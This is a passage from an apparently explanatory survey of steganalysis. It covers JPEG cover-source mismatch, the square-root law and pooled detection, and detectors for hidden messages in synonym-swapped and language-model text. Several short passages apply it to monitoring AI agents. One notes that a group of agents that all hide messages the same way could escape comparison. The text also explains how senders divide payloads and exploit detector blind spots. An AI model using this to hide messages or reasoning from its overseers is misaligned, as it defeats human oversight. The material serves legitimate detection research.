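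The clearest measurements concern the rounding method, which assumes that the program rounded each coefficient to the nearest whole number. The method seemed immune at first because it relies on how JPEG files work and assumes nothing about cameras or scenes. But many portable devices round toward zero instead, because that is cheap to build into a chip. A coefficient of 0.9 then becomes 0, and the error in a coefficient stored as 0 can be anything from −1 to 1. Its variance is 1/3, four times what rounding to the nearest whole number would produce. Most coefficients in a photograph end up as zeros, so clean pictures from these devices look as if they were full of hidden data. In *Steganography and its Detection in JPEG Images Obtained with the "TRUNC" Quantizer* (2020), Butora and Fridrich warned that an investigator who didn't know about such devices would have a false-alarm rate of 100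 percent.

Butora, Bas and Cogranne (2023), in *Analysis and Mitigation of the False Alarms of the Reverse JPEG Compatibility*, measured the damage. They started with two detectors tuned on covers from libjpeg, the most common JPEG software. One was a plain threshold on the variance of the rounding errors, and the other was SRNet trained on those errors. Each had a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent on covers from libjpeg. The same thresholds gave these false-alarm rates elsewhere:

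| Source of the covers | Variance threshold | SRNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures downloaded from Flickr | 11.9% | 15.8% |
| MozJPEG, a program that makes smaller files | 0.02% | 8.3% |
| Rounding toward zero | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Both detectors were nearly perfect on images from the same source as their training data. SRNet did worse than the simple threshold on the Flickr and MozJPEG pictures, apparently because it had learned more of the details of how libjpeg compresses images. MozJPEG sometimes slightly changes a coefficient after rounding it to make the file smaller, and SRNet probably misclassified these changes as a small payload.

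An investigator can also face the reverse problem, where the camera is familiar but the hiding method isn't. Mallet and colleagues call this stego-scheme mismatch. A different payload size is enough to cause it. Both kinds of mismatch have much the same symptoms, so an investigator can't tell which one is present just from an unexpected drop in a detector's performance.

### Training for a source nobody has described

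The obvious remedy is to train on pictures from as many sources as possible. The full ALASKA collection does this with 80,000 pictures from 479 sensors. Butora and colleagues went further and downloaded 301,000 quality-100 pictures from Flickr, made with whatever devices and programs people used. They had to assume that none of these pictures contained a hidden message.

Keeping false alarms on the Flickr pictures at 0.01 percent meant raising the variance threshold so far that the detection rate fell from 96 percent to 0.01 percent. A single number per picture can't distinguish the effects of an unusual program from those of a hidden message. SRNet uses much more of the information in the rounding errors, and after training on the Flickr pictures it caught 87 percent of the stego objects at the same false-alarm rate. It raised no false alarms on the separate test covers from libjpeg or MozJPEG.

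The test used 145,000 Flickr pictures, which is large enough to take seriously. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent corresponds to about 14 of those pictures, while most tests in this field would have had to estimate that rate from one picture or none. But the payload was large, at 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient, and the method still applied only to files of quality 100.

The new detector raised no false alarms on pictures that a program had rounded toward zero, but only because it classified them all as covers, including every stego object. Butora and colleagues found that its scores for these pictures were all close to zero, so it was in effect guessing. They then left unclassified any picture with a score between −2 and 2. This excluded all the pictures rounded toward zero and 5.7 percent of those from Flickr. Among the remaining Flickr pictures, the detector caught 93 percent of the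 stego objects. In a search where one picture in 100,000 carried such a payload, about one alarm in 12 would be real.

Training on more sources doesn't always help. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some mixtures of sources were ineffective, and a small, well-chosen mixture did better on real pictures than a large one. But it is hard to choose a good mixture when the investigator knows little about the pictures being examined.

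A second approach is to work out where a picture came from and then use a detector trained for that source. *Facing the cover source mismatch on JPHide* (2018) tried this on JPHide, one of the programs in the eBay search. One classifier identified how the picture had been processed, which it could do even when the picture contained hidden data. A second classifier, trained on pictures processed the same way, then looked for the hidden data. This worked better than training one detector on a mixture of sources, and nearly as well as using a detector trained on exactly the right source. Binghamton had done something similar in ALASKA by keeping a separate detector for each JPEG quality. That was easier because a JPEG file records its compression settings, whereas it doesn't record sharpening or denoising. The method also works only if the investigator has prepared for the kind of processing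 that was used.

The newest approach builds a training set to match the suspect source. Abecidan and colleagues assume that the investigator has a few hundred pictures from that source but doesn't know which of them carry payloads or how the pictures were processed. Their program, TADA, learns a filter that makes the noise in raw ALASKA photographs resemble the noise in the suspect pictures. The investigator can then hide payloads in half of the filtered photographs and train a detector on the full set.

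TADA's filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its eight neighbors:

$$\begin{pmatrix} b & c & b\\ c & a & c\\ b & c & b\end{pmatrix},\qquad a+4(b+c)=1$$

The condition keeps the overall brightness unchanged and leaves only two numbers to learn, which is probably why 500 unlabeled pictures can be enough. Training compares the noise in the two sets of pictures by how neighboring pixels vary together and by the overall spread of values, and it penalizes filters that produce unnatural pictures. The spread is included because correlations between pixels don't change when all the noise doubles in size. A filter chosen by correlations alone, which was an earlier idea, could match them perfectly and still produce noise of the wrong strength.

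TADA avoids most of the hidden data in the suspect pictures, which could otherwise distort the comparison. The investigator calculates where adaptive embedding would probably make its changes and compares only patches where the probability of a change is below 1 percent. TADA learned a useful filter even in a test where every suspect picture carried a payload. Abecidan and colleagues report substantial gains over both mixtures and matching, on both artificial and real sources.

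The calculation requires the hiding method, which an investigator often doesn't know. *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of TADA, says that it is oversimplistic to assume one filter can imitate any processing, and that TADA can't work properly when the suspect pictures were processed in different ways. It suggests sorting the pictures into groups first, but a person who posts from a phone, a laptop and several apps may not leave enough pictures in any one group.

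New image sources keep appearing. *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?* considers AI-generated pictures, which never passed through a lens or sensor and which few existing detectors were trained on. A sender who knows about mismatch can also look for an unfamiliar source.

A detector for AI messages could also decline to judge messages from an unfamiliar model or format and pass them to another check. Its error rates should be reported with the share of messages it declines, because a detector can get a very low false-alarm rate by labeling every unfamiliar message innocent.

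## The square-root law and judging a sender from many messages

Entrants in the contests had to judge whether a single picture carried a payload. Anyone who relies on steganography will probably send many pictures, and a monitor who keeps them can combine the evidence from all of them. Andrew Ker, at Oxford, worked out how much this limits the sender. Under the square-root law, if a sender's model of covers is imperfect, the payload they can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the space available. Ker dates the idea to a 2004 experiment, which suggested that safe payloads grow more slowly than covers do. Ker guessed the square root in 2005 and proved a first version in 2006.

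### Why the safe payload grows so slowly

In the earlier example, the covers were made of independent bits, 60 percent of them ones, and a payload in every bit gave a divergence of about 0.029 per bit. If the sender uses only a tenth of the bits, the share of ones falls to 59 percent and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 per bit. A tenth of the payload therefore leaves only a hundredth of the evidence.

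This happens because the KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and can never be negative. Like any smooth curve at its lowest point, it is flat there. For a small change rate $\beta$, it therefore grows with the square of $\beta$, and over $N$ independent elements the evidence adds up to

$$D\approx N c\,\beta^2,$$

where $c$ depends on how badly the embedding fits the covers. To keep $D$ at some tolerable level $d$, the sender has to choose

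$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{d}{cN}},\qquad\text{which allows}\qquad N\beta=\sqrt{\frac{dN}{c}}\ \text{ changes in total.}$$

If hiding 10,000 bits in a picture of a million pixels is safe, hiding about 100,000 bits in a picture of 100 million pixels is equally safe. The picture is a hundred times larger but the safe payload is only ten times larger, so the sender has to lower the rate from 0.01 bits per pixel to 0.001. Keeping the old rate in the larger picture would leave a hundred times as much evidence.

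The same arithmetic applies to a series of pictures. A sender who plans to send 100 pictures instead of one can hide ten times as much in total, with a tenth as much in each. If the sender keeps hiding the same amount in every picture, each one adds the same amount of evidence, and a good enough detector will eventually have enough to detect the hiding.

### Proofs and an exception

*Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) restates Ker's proof about batches of covers for a total payload of $m$ bits in $N$ covers. If $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt N$, there is a detector that approaches perfect accuracy as $N$ increases. If $m$ grows more slowly, the sender can spread the payload equally over all the covers, and every detector that combines separate readings of them approaches random guessing. The proof assumes that the covers are uniform and that both sides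 know how many there are.

A single picture can count as a batch of small blocks, but neighboring blocks in a photograph resemble each other, so they aren't independent evidence. In 2009 Filler, Ker and Fridrich proved the square-root law for covers that form a stationary Markov chain, where the probabilities for each element depend on the element before it, by the same rule throughout. Their proof still requires the embedding changes to be independent of one another. Later versions cover Markov random fields, where a pixel can depend on neighbors on every side. Real photographs don't fit any of these models exactly, so Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, separates the theorems from the rule of thumb, which Ker considers a robust guide.

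The law does not apply to a sender who can draw stego objects exactly from the distribution of covers. For that sender, $c$ is zero, so more data gives the monitor no more evidence, and the payload can grow in direct proportion to the amount of cover.

Even with a very good imitation, the safe payload grows only with the square root of $N$, though cutting $c$ to a hundredth multiplies it by ten. A sender who invents whole objects from a slightly wrong model may be worse off, since every object adds a little divergence however small its payload. Vlasov considers exact knowledge of the covers unlikely in practice. That is surely right for photographs but less clear for text from a language model, whose probabilities a sender can look up.

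### Testing the law on photographs

Ker, Tomáš Pevný, Jan Kodovský and Jessica Fridrich tested the law with real hiding programs in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008). They used three hiding methods, some for pixels and some for JPEG files, and four detectors, and they varied the sizes of both covers and payloads. In the JPEG test that Vlasov reproduces, as the covers got larger, the payload either stayed fixed, grew with the square root of the cover's size, or grew in proportion to it. The law predicts that detection should get harder in the first case, stay about the same in the second and get easier in the third. The measurements agreed closely with the law.

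By 2019 both sides had better tools, so Vlasov repeated the JPEG test with J-UNIWARD and a rich model of 22,510 statistics. One set of pictures consisted of 9,539 photographs that a single Flickr user had taken with one camera. Vlasov cropped them to ten different sizes, keeping the middle of each picture, and chose the payloads so that all the rules gave the same number of bits at a medium size. The experiments took ten months of computing time. For three of the sizes, the rules give these payloads in bits:

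| How the payload grows | 0.8 million pixels | 3.1 million pixels | 7.1 million pixels | Detector's accuracy in larger pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 | Falls |
| With $\sqrt N$ | 36,000 | 70,000 | 105,000 | Roughly constant |
| With $\sqrt N\log N$ | 33,000 | 70,000 | 111,000 | Slightly closer to constant |
| With $N$ | 19,000 | 70,000 | 158,000 | Rises |

The same pattern appeared in 10,000 pictures from BOSSbase, which came from several cameras.

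The logarithm in the third row comes from coding. The derivation limits the number of changes, and modern codes get more bits out of each change when changes are rare. By the entropy formula that HUGO's designers used, each change can carry 8.1 bits when one pixel in 100 is changed, and 11.4 bits when one in 1,000 is. Going from a million pixels to 100 million could then allow 14 times the payload instead of ten. Vlasov's data fit this version a little better, but the two rules differ by less than 10 percent over the sizes in the table, so the experiment can hardly distinguish between them. The cropping adds some doubt too, because the middle of a photograph may be easier or harder to judge than the rest.

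Bits per pixel is therefore a poor unit for comparing experiments. In *Backpack*, Xu's network made far fewer errors against J-UNIWARD than Tang and colleagues had measured at the same payload rate. The law may partly explain this because the pictures in *Backpack* were larger, although they also came from a different collection. Vlasov suggests using bits per square root of a pixel instead, which would make such results easier to compare.

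### Pooling weak evidence

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of covers and catches only 5 percent of stego objects. It is nearly useless for judging one picture. But if a monitor runs it on 200 pictures from each user, it will flag about two from an innocent user and about ten from a user who hides something in every picture. Only about one innocent user in 25,000 would get ten or more flags by chance, if the false alarms are independent. Acting on each flagged picture separately would not work, because 87 percent of innocent users would have at least one.

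Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* named this approach in 2006. Pooled steganalysis combines weak evidence from many objects to judge their sender. In batch steganography, the sender divides a payload among many covers. Ker had in mind a criminal with a large collection of innocent photographs on a computer, and investigators who seize the computer without knowing which pictures to examine.

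The sender in Ker's analysis wants to fill a share $B$ of the collection's total capacity. If $B$ is 1 percent, the sender can hide a little data in every picture, fill 1 percent of the pictures completely and leave the rest alone, or do something in between. The investigator has a detector that, like RS analysis, estimates how full each picture is. The estimates contain errors, and a clean picture is as likely to get a small negative reading as a small positive one.

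The simplest way to pool the readings is to count the positive ones. About 500 of 1,000 clean pictures should give positive readings, give or take 16. With errors of the size that Ker found typical, a payload of 1 percent in every picture raises the count to about 790, far more than chance could plausibly explain. Packing the same total payload into ten full pictures raises the count to only about 505, which is well within the normal variation. A sender facing this test should therefore always concentrate the payload in as few pictures as possible.

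Averaging the readings removes that advantage, since the average rises by 1 percentage point either way. But a few very wrong readings can distort an average. If extreme errors were rare enough, 100 times as many pictures would make the average ten times as precise. The errors in Ker's collection had such heavy tails that the gain would be only about sixfold. Ker therefore advises detector builders to prevent extreme errors even when the typical error is already small.

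A likelihood-ratio test uses more of the information. Let $\psi(x)$ be the probability density of a reading $x$ from a clean picture. If a share $r$ of the pictures is filled to a level $p$, the readings should follow

$$f(x)=(1-r)\,\psi(x)+r\,\psi(x-p).$$

The investigator finds the $r$ and $p$ that best fit the readings and checks how much better they fit than the assumption that every picture is clean. Ker proved that the sender's best response to this test is to spread a very small payload over all the pictures. For payloads above a certain size, calculations suggested that the sender should instead fill as few pictures as possible, and no strategy between these two was ever best.

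Ker tested these methods on LSB replacement with 14,000 photographs from a stock-photo disc, in batches of up to 4,000. For single pictures, even a full payload gave a false-alarm rate of about 0.02 percent when the detector caught half of the stego objects. That is too high for a search of millions of files, and most payloads would be much smaller. Pooling could detect far smaller payloads. It began to work, still unreliably, at 10 pictures with $B$ at 1 percent, at 100 pictures with 0.3 percent and at 1,000 pictures with 0.1 percent. Adding pictures beyond those numbers reduced false alarms very quickly. The three points fit the square-root law well, since the total payload at which pooling began to work grew tenfold when the number of pictures grew a hundredfold.

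Averaging generally worked best for these batch sizes, though the likelihood-ratio test seemed likely to overtake it in larger ones. In most of the tests where the choice mattered, the sender was safer concentrating the payload than spreading it out. This surprised Ker, since the natural instinct is to spread the payload thinly. Concentrating can't be safer against every detector, because an investigator who counts only very high readings will easily catch full pictures and miss everything else. The sender's best choice therefore depends on how the investigator pools the readings, and an investigator who uses several methods leaves the sender no obviously safe option.

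Pooling also magnifies small faults in the detector. On the stock photographs, readings averaged only 0.018 percentage points too high. Ker found that the bias was commonly 0.5 points or more on other kinds of picture, such as uncompressed color photographs. A detector that reads every clean picture 0.5 points too high gives an innocent sender the same results that an unbiased detector gives a sender who has filled 0.5 percent of every picture. With enough pictures, the pooled test will therefore flag the innocent sender with high statistical confidence.

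This is a more dangerous form of cover-source mismatch, because collecting more evidence makes the error worse. The false alarms in the example of 200 pictures wouldn't be independent either if one user owned an unusual camera. If that user's pictures were flagged as often as the BOSS winners' detector flagged covers from the missing camera, the user would set off about 94 alarms despite being innocent. Ker found that training the detector on the right kind of covers removed the bias, but an investigator often doesn't know which kind that is. Setting the threshold high enough to allow for the largest plausible bias is safer, but it means missing small payloads.

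### When the sender has a detector too

Adaptive embedding made pooling more complicated, because the same payload affects a detector's score much more in some pictures than in others. *Practical Strategies for Content-Adaptive Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* considers a monitor who knows how the sender divides the payload. The best way to pool is then a matched filter, which gives more weight to the pictures where a payload would show most:

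$$\sum_i d_i\,s_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the detector's score for picture $i$, and $s_i$ is how much the score should rise if that picture holds its part of the payload. A picture with an expected rise of 2 counts 20 times as much as one with an expected rise of 0.1. Calculating the rises exactly would require the original covers, so a real monitor has to estimate them or use a plain average.

Detectors can also help a sender decide how to divide a payload among pictures. *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation* (Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich, 2024) found that when a detector guided this choice, the safe payload grew with the number of pictures to the power of 0.85, for at least tens of thousands of pictures. At that rate, 100 times as many pictures allow about 50 times the payload, instead of the ten times allowed by the square-root law. This doesn't contradict the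 theorems. They assume that a sender can't use any sizable part of the cover with almost no risk of detection, but real detectors have blind spots.

The gain depends partly on the sender knowing the monitor's detector. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) compared three neural networks and a rich model on series of 16 to 4,096 pictures, holding the monitor's average error at 20 percent. When both sides used the same detector, the exponent was around 0.8 or a little higher. When the monitor used SRNet, the exponent fell to about 0.65 if the sender had a different network and to 0.50, as the square-root law predicts, if the sender had a rich model. With some other pairs of networks, the mismatch made almost no difference. Dworetzky and Fridrich advise monitors to keep their detectors secret and to make them different from anything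 a sender is likely to have. Even a weaker detector can slow the growth of the safe payload if it is different enough.

### Looking for the odd one out

Pooling still starts from a detector trained or tuned for a known hiding method. Ker and Pevný tried to do without one by comparing users with each other. Most people on a social network don't hide messages in their photographs, so a person who does should stand out.

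Ker and Pevný (2012), in *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets*, tested this on pictures downloaded from a social networking site, with up to 4,000 users and up to 200 pictures from each. The users had different cameras, habits and subjects, so even the innocent ones differed from each other in ways that laboratory tests usually avoid.

For each picture, the method calculates the same kind of statistics that trained detectors use. It then measures how far apart two users are. Ker and Pevny (2014), in *The Steganographer is the Outlier*, use a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, which treats each user's pictures as a sample from a distribution. Let $k$ be a function that scores how similar two pictures' statistics are, and let a bar stand for an average over pairs of pictures. For user $A$ with pictures $a$ and user $B$ with pictures $b$,

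$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(a,a')}+\overline{k(b,b')}-2\,\overline{k(a,b)}.$$

If two pictures by the same user have an average similarity of 0.8, and so do two pictures by different users, the result is zero. If the average for pictures by different users is only 0.7, the result is 0.2. A single odd photograph has little effect on these averages, but a slight shift in all of a user's pictures can show up clearly.

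The last step is to decide which users are unusual. Ker and Pevný had earlier used hierarchical clustering, which groups users by merging the most similar ones first. In 2012 they replaced it with the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a user is with how isolated that user's nearest neighbors are. If a user's nearest neighbors are at a distance of 6, but those neighbors' own nearest neighbors are at a distance of 2, the user's score is roughly 3, which is suspicious. A user who is also 6 away from the nearest neighbors, but in a sparse region where everyone is about that far apart, gets a score of about 1. This makes the method somewhat less likely to flag small groups of people with uncommon cameras.

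The method ranks all the users by this score. Ker and Pevný found it more accurate than clustering, and it could pick out a guilty user who sent moderate payloads among thousands of other users and hundreds of thousands of pictures. An investigator who can't be sure the top-ranked user is guilty can still examine a short list. The top ten of 4,000 users make up only 0.25 percent of the total, and examining them is far less work than checking every picture that a detector flags.

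None of this requires training on stego objects, because the other users' pictures show what is normal at that place and time. The investigator doesn't need to know the hiding method, the payload size or how the sender divided the payload. The method does rely on some knowledge of steganography, because researchers chose statistics that embedding disturbs. If the statistics described faces or colors instead, the method would pick out users whose pictures have unusual content.

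The method may still flag innocent people. Someone who runs every photograph through a rare editing program can be an outlier, and someone always ranks first, even when nobody is guilty. A high rank is a reason to look more closely, but it gives little indication of how likely the person is to be guilty. The method can also fail if many users hide messages in the same way, because they then resemble one another and none stands out.

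Someone monitoring AI agents could store each agent's messages together and compare them with those of other agents doing similar work, even without known examples of hidden messages. The comparison could still miss a large group of agents that all hide messages the same way.

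## Detecting hidden messages in edited and generated text

Text has much less room for hidden data than images do. A sender can slightly change millions of pixels in a photograph without anyone noticing, but a letter has only a few hundred words, and a reader notices most changes to them. For a long time, most programs hid messages by editing an existing text, usually by swapping words for synonyms.

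### Swapping synonyms

An early program of this kind was Tyrannosaurus Lex, or T-Lex, which Keith Winstein wrote in 1998 and published on a page called *Lexical Steganography*. It takes sets of synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and numbers the words in each set alphabetically. *Attacks on Lexical Natural Language Steganography Systems* (Taskiran, Topkara and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a sentence that can call San Jose a decent, fine, great or wonderful little metropolis or town. The four adjectives and two nouns give eight combinations, enough to encode three bits. The bits 101 represent the number five, which selects "great" and "town".

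Few words can be swapped this freely. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the edge of a river, so T-Lex leaves out words whose meanings don't match closely enough, which leaves only about 30 percent of WordNet's single words. Wilson, Blunsom and Ker (2015), in *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter*, put T-Lex's capacity at about 0.1 bits per sentence. At that rate, a 100-character message needs a text of about 8,000 sentences.

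Even close synonyms don't fit every context. When Taskiran and colleagues hid a short message in *Pride and Prejudice*, "soon afterwards dispatched" became "soon subsequently dispatched", and "say nothing of the bad" became "say nada of the bad". Their detector looked for such oddities with eight simple language models, trained on 30,000 sentences of Reuters news to estimate how likely each word is after the two before it. For each suspect sentence, they gave a classifier figures such as the probability of the whole sentence and of its least likely word.

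Taskiran and colleagues tested the classifier on 669 altered sentences and 8,331 clean ones. It caught 84.9 percent of the altered sentences but classified only 38.6 percent of the clean ones correctly. At those rates it flagged about 5,700 sentences, of which about 570 were altered. About one in ten flagged sentences was therefore altered, compared with about one in 13 in the whole test set. News is a hard case because it is full of names that were not in a language model's training data. The researchers expected better results from judging several consecutive sentences together.

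Designers could use the same clue. The program in Chang and Clark (2014) checks each synonym against Google's counts of word sequences before using it. Wilson, Blunsom and Ker's own system, CoverTweet, rewrites tweets with rules from a large database of paraphrases, and a person then picks the most fluent version that carries the right bits. It can hide four bits in a tweet, and human judges couldn't tell the results from ordinary tweets.

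The same three researchers then built a detector for CoverTweet. They applied Kerckhoffs's principle by calculating some of the detector's statistics from CoverTweet's paraphrase database. For single tweets with one hidden bit, the area under the ROC curve was 0.67 for T-Lex, 0.55 for an automatic version of CoverTweet and 0.51 for the version with a human operator, where guessing gives 0.5. Some tweets already carry the right bit and need no change, so no detector could tell them from covers. Pooling 100 tweets from each user raised the area for automatic CoverTweet to 0.96. With a human operator and four bits per tweet, the detector's error rate on batches of 100 tweets was 21 percent, though that test used tweets from only ten people.

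Pooling tweets improved detection only when the detector had been trained on the same kind of tweets it was tested on. A detector trained on CoverTweet's automatic output was unreliable on human-edited tweets, and its accuracy fell as Wilson and colleagues pooled more of them. Ker had warned of the same problem with images, where pooling more evidence magnifies a detector's bias.

### Letting the payload choose the words

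A language model can write a new text that carries the payload, so the sender doesn't need an existing text to edit. Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki did this in *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs* (2017), using a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word and predicts what comes next. The sender and receiver randomly divide the vocabulary into bins and keep the division secret. With four bins, each bin stands for two bits, and the network must choose its next word from the bin that matches the next two bits of the payload. In one example, the five words "I am attaching an NDA" carry ten bits.

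At two bits per word, an average tweet can hold 32 bits, compared with 2.8 for the best earlier Twitter system. But the most natural next word is often in a bin that the hidden message rules out, so the text becomes less natural. Fang and colleagues measured this effect with perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Perplexity was 135 with no hidden message, 191 at one bit per word, 381 at two and 833 at three. Fang and colleagues left tests against detectors for later work.

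RNN-Stega, which Zhong-Liang Yang and colleagues published in 2019, made better use of the network's predictions. Yan and colleagues describe how it ranks the possible next words, keeps a pool of the most likely ones, and can assign their bits with Huffman coding, a standard method that gives likelier words shorter codes. The sender writes the word whose code matches the next bits of the payload. An encrypted payload looks random, so a word with a code of $\ell$ bits appears with probability $2^{-\ell}$. If three words have probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 percent, their codes can be 0, 10 and 11, and each word appears with exactly the probability the model assigned to it.

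Most probabilities don't fit so neatly. Suppose the model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each word gets a one-bit code, so random bits pick each one half the time. These are the same proportions as in the earlier example of covers made of bits, so the KL divergence is again about 0.029 bits per choice, or 2.9 bits over 100 choices. Over those 100 choices, ordinary text would use the likelier word about 60 times and text with a payload about 50 times, each give or take five, so the two ranges still overlap. Over 400 choices, the expected counts are 240 and 200, each give or take only ten, so a detector that knows the probabilities will rarely confuse the two kinds of text, even if every word is plausible.

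RNN-Stega never uses words outside its limited pool, which leaves another trace. If 5 percent of the words in ordinary text fell outside the pool, an ordinary text of 100 words would have less than a 1 percent chance of containing none of them.

According to Yan and colleagues, *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (2019) made the average divergence per step a formal measure of security. Another group applied arithmetic coding to language models that year. Arithmetic coding follows the model's probabilities much more closely than Huffman coding does, and some later methods leave those probabilities unchanged.

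### Fluent text can be easier to detect

In 2021 Yang and colleagues reported that when generated text hides a message, looking natural to a reader can conflict with matching ordinary text statistically. Making the text more fluent can make it easier to detect. A program that always picks likely words writes smooth sentences, but people regularly use words to which a model assigns low probability.

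Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, provide figures that show the conflict. They trained copies of the language model GPT-2 on film, news and Twitter text and used them to generate sentences with payloads. They compared Huffman coding, arithmetic coding and a method that sorts words into groups with nearly equal total probability. These are the results for the film sentences:

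| Source of the sentences | Average perplexity | Accuracy of seven older detectors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 254 | – |
| Huffman coding | 119 | 77–82% |
| Arithmetic coding | 262 | 68–74% |
| Grouping | 256 | 67–73% |

The Huffman-coded sentences were the most predictable and the easiest to detect, though a designer might take predictability as a sign of quality. Fang's method instead produces words that are too surprising. A detector therefore has to compare perplexity with the normal level for that kind of text, because a monitor who looks only for clumsy writing would miss the Huffman-coded sentences.

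The conflict also affects hiding methods that match the statistics well. *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2024) points out that a good statistical score doesn't show that a text looks natural to people. Text can follow a small model's probabilities perfectly and still be nonsense.

Yang and colleagues responded with VAE-Stega, a program meant to satisfy readers and statistical tests at once. Later detectors found its messages fairly easily.

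### From recurrent networks to large language models

Early text detectors, like the first image detectors, used statistics that researchers chose by hand. Neural networks largely replaced them from 2019 on. Recurrent networks process a sentence one word at a time, while convolutional networks apply filters to short runs of words, as they do to patches of pixels. Many later detectors start from BERT, a network that Google first trained to fill in missing words in a huge collection of text. *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (2021) observes that researchers had mostly treated detection as ordinary text classification, so their progress depended on better general methods for representing text.

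Bai and colleagues fine-tuned large language models to detect whether a sentence contained a hidden message. The training changed less than 0.1 percent of a Llama model's seven billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, Llama did little better than guessing. Afterward, it correctly classified 89 to 91 percent of the film sentences, depending on the hiding method, and 78 to 82 percent of the tweets.

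Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, tested a similar detector, LSGC, against harder text. One set of messages came from VAE-Stega, at five bits per word. Another came from LLsM, a hiding program based on a large language model that had learned from GPT-4's writing, at one or two bits per word. This table shows accuracy on VAE-Stega's tweets with arithmetic coding and on LLsM's text at one of its settings:

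| Detector | VAE-Stega, 5 bits per word | LLsM, 1 bit per word | LLsM, 2 bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 54% | 52% | 60% |
| Recurrent and convolutional network | 59% | 64% | 69% |
| Best of three BERT-based detectors | 79% | 67% | 74% |
| Bai and colleagues' Llama detector | 78% | 65% | 72% |
| LSGC (better of two versions) | 93% | 71% | 84% |

LSGC's accuracy was an impressive 92 to 99 percent across all the VAE-Stega sets, but five bits per word is a very large payload, equal to 50 bits in a ten-word tweet. Across the LLsM sets, its accuracy was only 69 to 84 percent. It fell to about 67 percent when LLsM's texts had a mixture of embedding rates, which a monitor might face if it didn't know how much the sender was hiding.

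The Llama detector had beaten the older methods by a wide margin in Bai and colleagues' own experiments, but here it was no better than BERT. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of parameters that its fine-tuning changed. Their results only partly support this explanation. On the mixed LLsM texts, training eight times as many parameters raised one version of LSGC from 58 to 67 percent, but the other only from 65 to 68. The amount of data may also matter, since Tang and colleagues trained on roughly 1,200 texts from each set, about a tenth of what Bai and colleagues used. They tested on only about 400, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little.

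Detectors still rarely use large language models. Of the 60 neural-network detectors that Yan and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only five could use one. A detector from 2025 combines a language model with a database of common-sense facts to catch statements on social media that don't make sense together.

### What the benchmarks cover

The 60 detectors were also tested on a narrow range of text. Yan and colleagues count 46 tested on Twitter messages, 43 on IMDB film reviews and 31 on a collection of American news articles, so at least 29 were tested on both tweets and film reviews. The three collections date from 2009, 2011 and 2017. Using the same texts makes detectors easier to compare, but the results give little idea of how they would perform on business emails, computer code or the reports that AI agents write.

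Accuracy on these benchmarks is usually measured on an even mix of covers and stego objects. The fine-tuned Llama model classified 89 percent of the film sentences correctly when messages were hidden with arithmetic coding. It caught 91 percent of the stego sentences and wrongly flagged nearly 13 percent of the covers. At those rates, if one sentence in 1,000 contained a hidden message, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* is unusual in training its detector for a setting where covers outnumber stego texts.

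Hidden messages are harder to detect in short texts. Bai and colleagues' detectors were right less than 80 percent of the time on sentences of fewer than ten tokens, at least 90 percent of the time on sentences of more than 20, and every time on those of more than 70. Their tweets averaged about 11 tokens and their film sentences about 26, which probably explains much of the difference in results between the two. The detector wrongly flagged one tweet that consisted only of the word "Yay". A word like that contains almost no evidence, so a better model can't help much. A monitor can instead wait for a longer text or pool many short ones from the same sender.

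Changing the kind of text causes the same problem as cover-source mismatch in images. Bai and colleagues trained one general detector on film sentences that hid data with arithmetic coding, tweets that hid data with Huffman coding, and clean examples of both. They then tested it on other text collections and hiding methods, each time using 1,000 clean sentences and about 1,000 with hidden data.

| Kind of text | Clean text in training? | False-alarm rate | Stego sentences caught, by hiding method |
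|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | Yes | 5.3% | 76–94% |
| Tweets | Yes | 21.7% | 77–82% |
| IMDB reviews | No | 3.3% | 92–99% |
| News | No | 12.4% | 67–76% |
| Common-sense statements | No | 22.5% | 69–76% |

The detector did well on the IMDB reviews, which came from an unfamiliar collection but covered a familiar subject. Its false-alarm rate was more than twice as high for news as for film sentences, and it missed more payloads in news. A Llama model trained on news had classified 88 to 90 percent of the news sentences correctly, compared with 77 to 82 percent for the general detector. The results for tweets show that familiar text can be difficult too.

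Changing the hiding method hurt detection less than changing the kind of text. On film sentences, the general detector caught 90 percent of the payloads hidden by grouping and 76 percent of those hidden with Discop, though neither method was in its training data. The Discop result is surprising because Discop chooses each word with the same probability as the language model would.

### A hidden message or just machine text

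If Discop works as designed, its sentences have the same distribution as sentences the model writes with no payload, so no detector could tell the two apart by their words. But the covers in this test were sentences written by people. The detector could succeed by distinguishing machine-written sentences from human ones, without finding any trace of a payload.

This problem affects most of the field. In the usual test, as Yan and colleagues describe it, the covers are human sentences from a collection, and a language model produces the stego texts by continuing the openings of those sentences. A detector's accuracy then reflects both how well it finds the effects of embedding and how well it recognizes machine text. Recognizing machine text might have been enough to raise suspicion when few people used language models, but it does not help someone monitoring an AI system, who already knows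 that a machine wrote every message.

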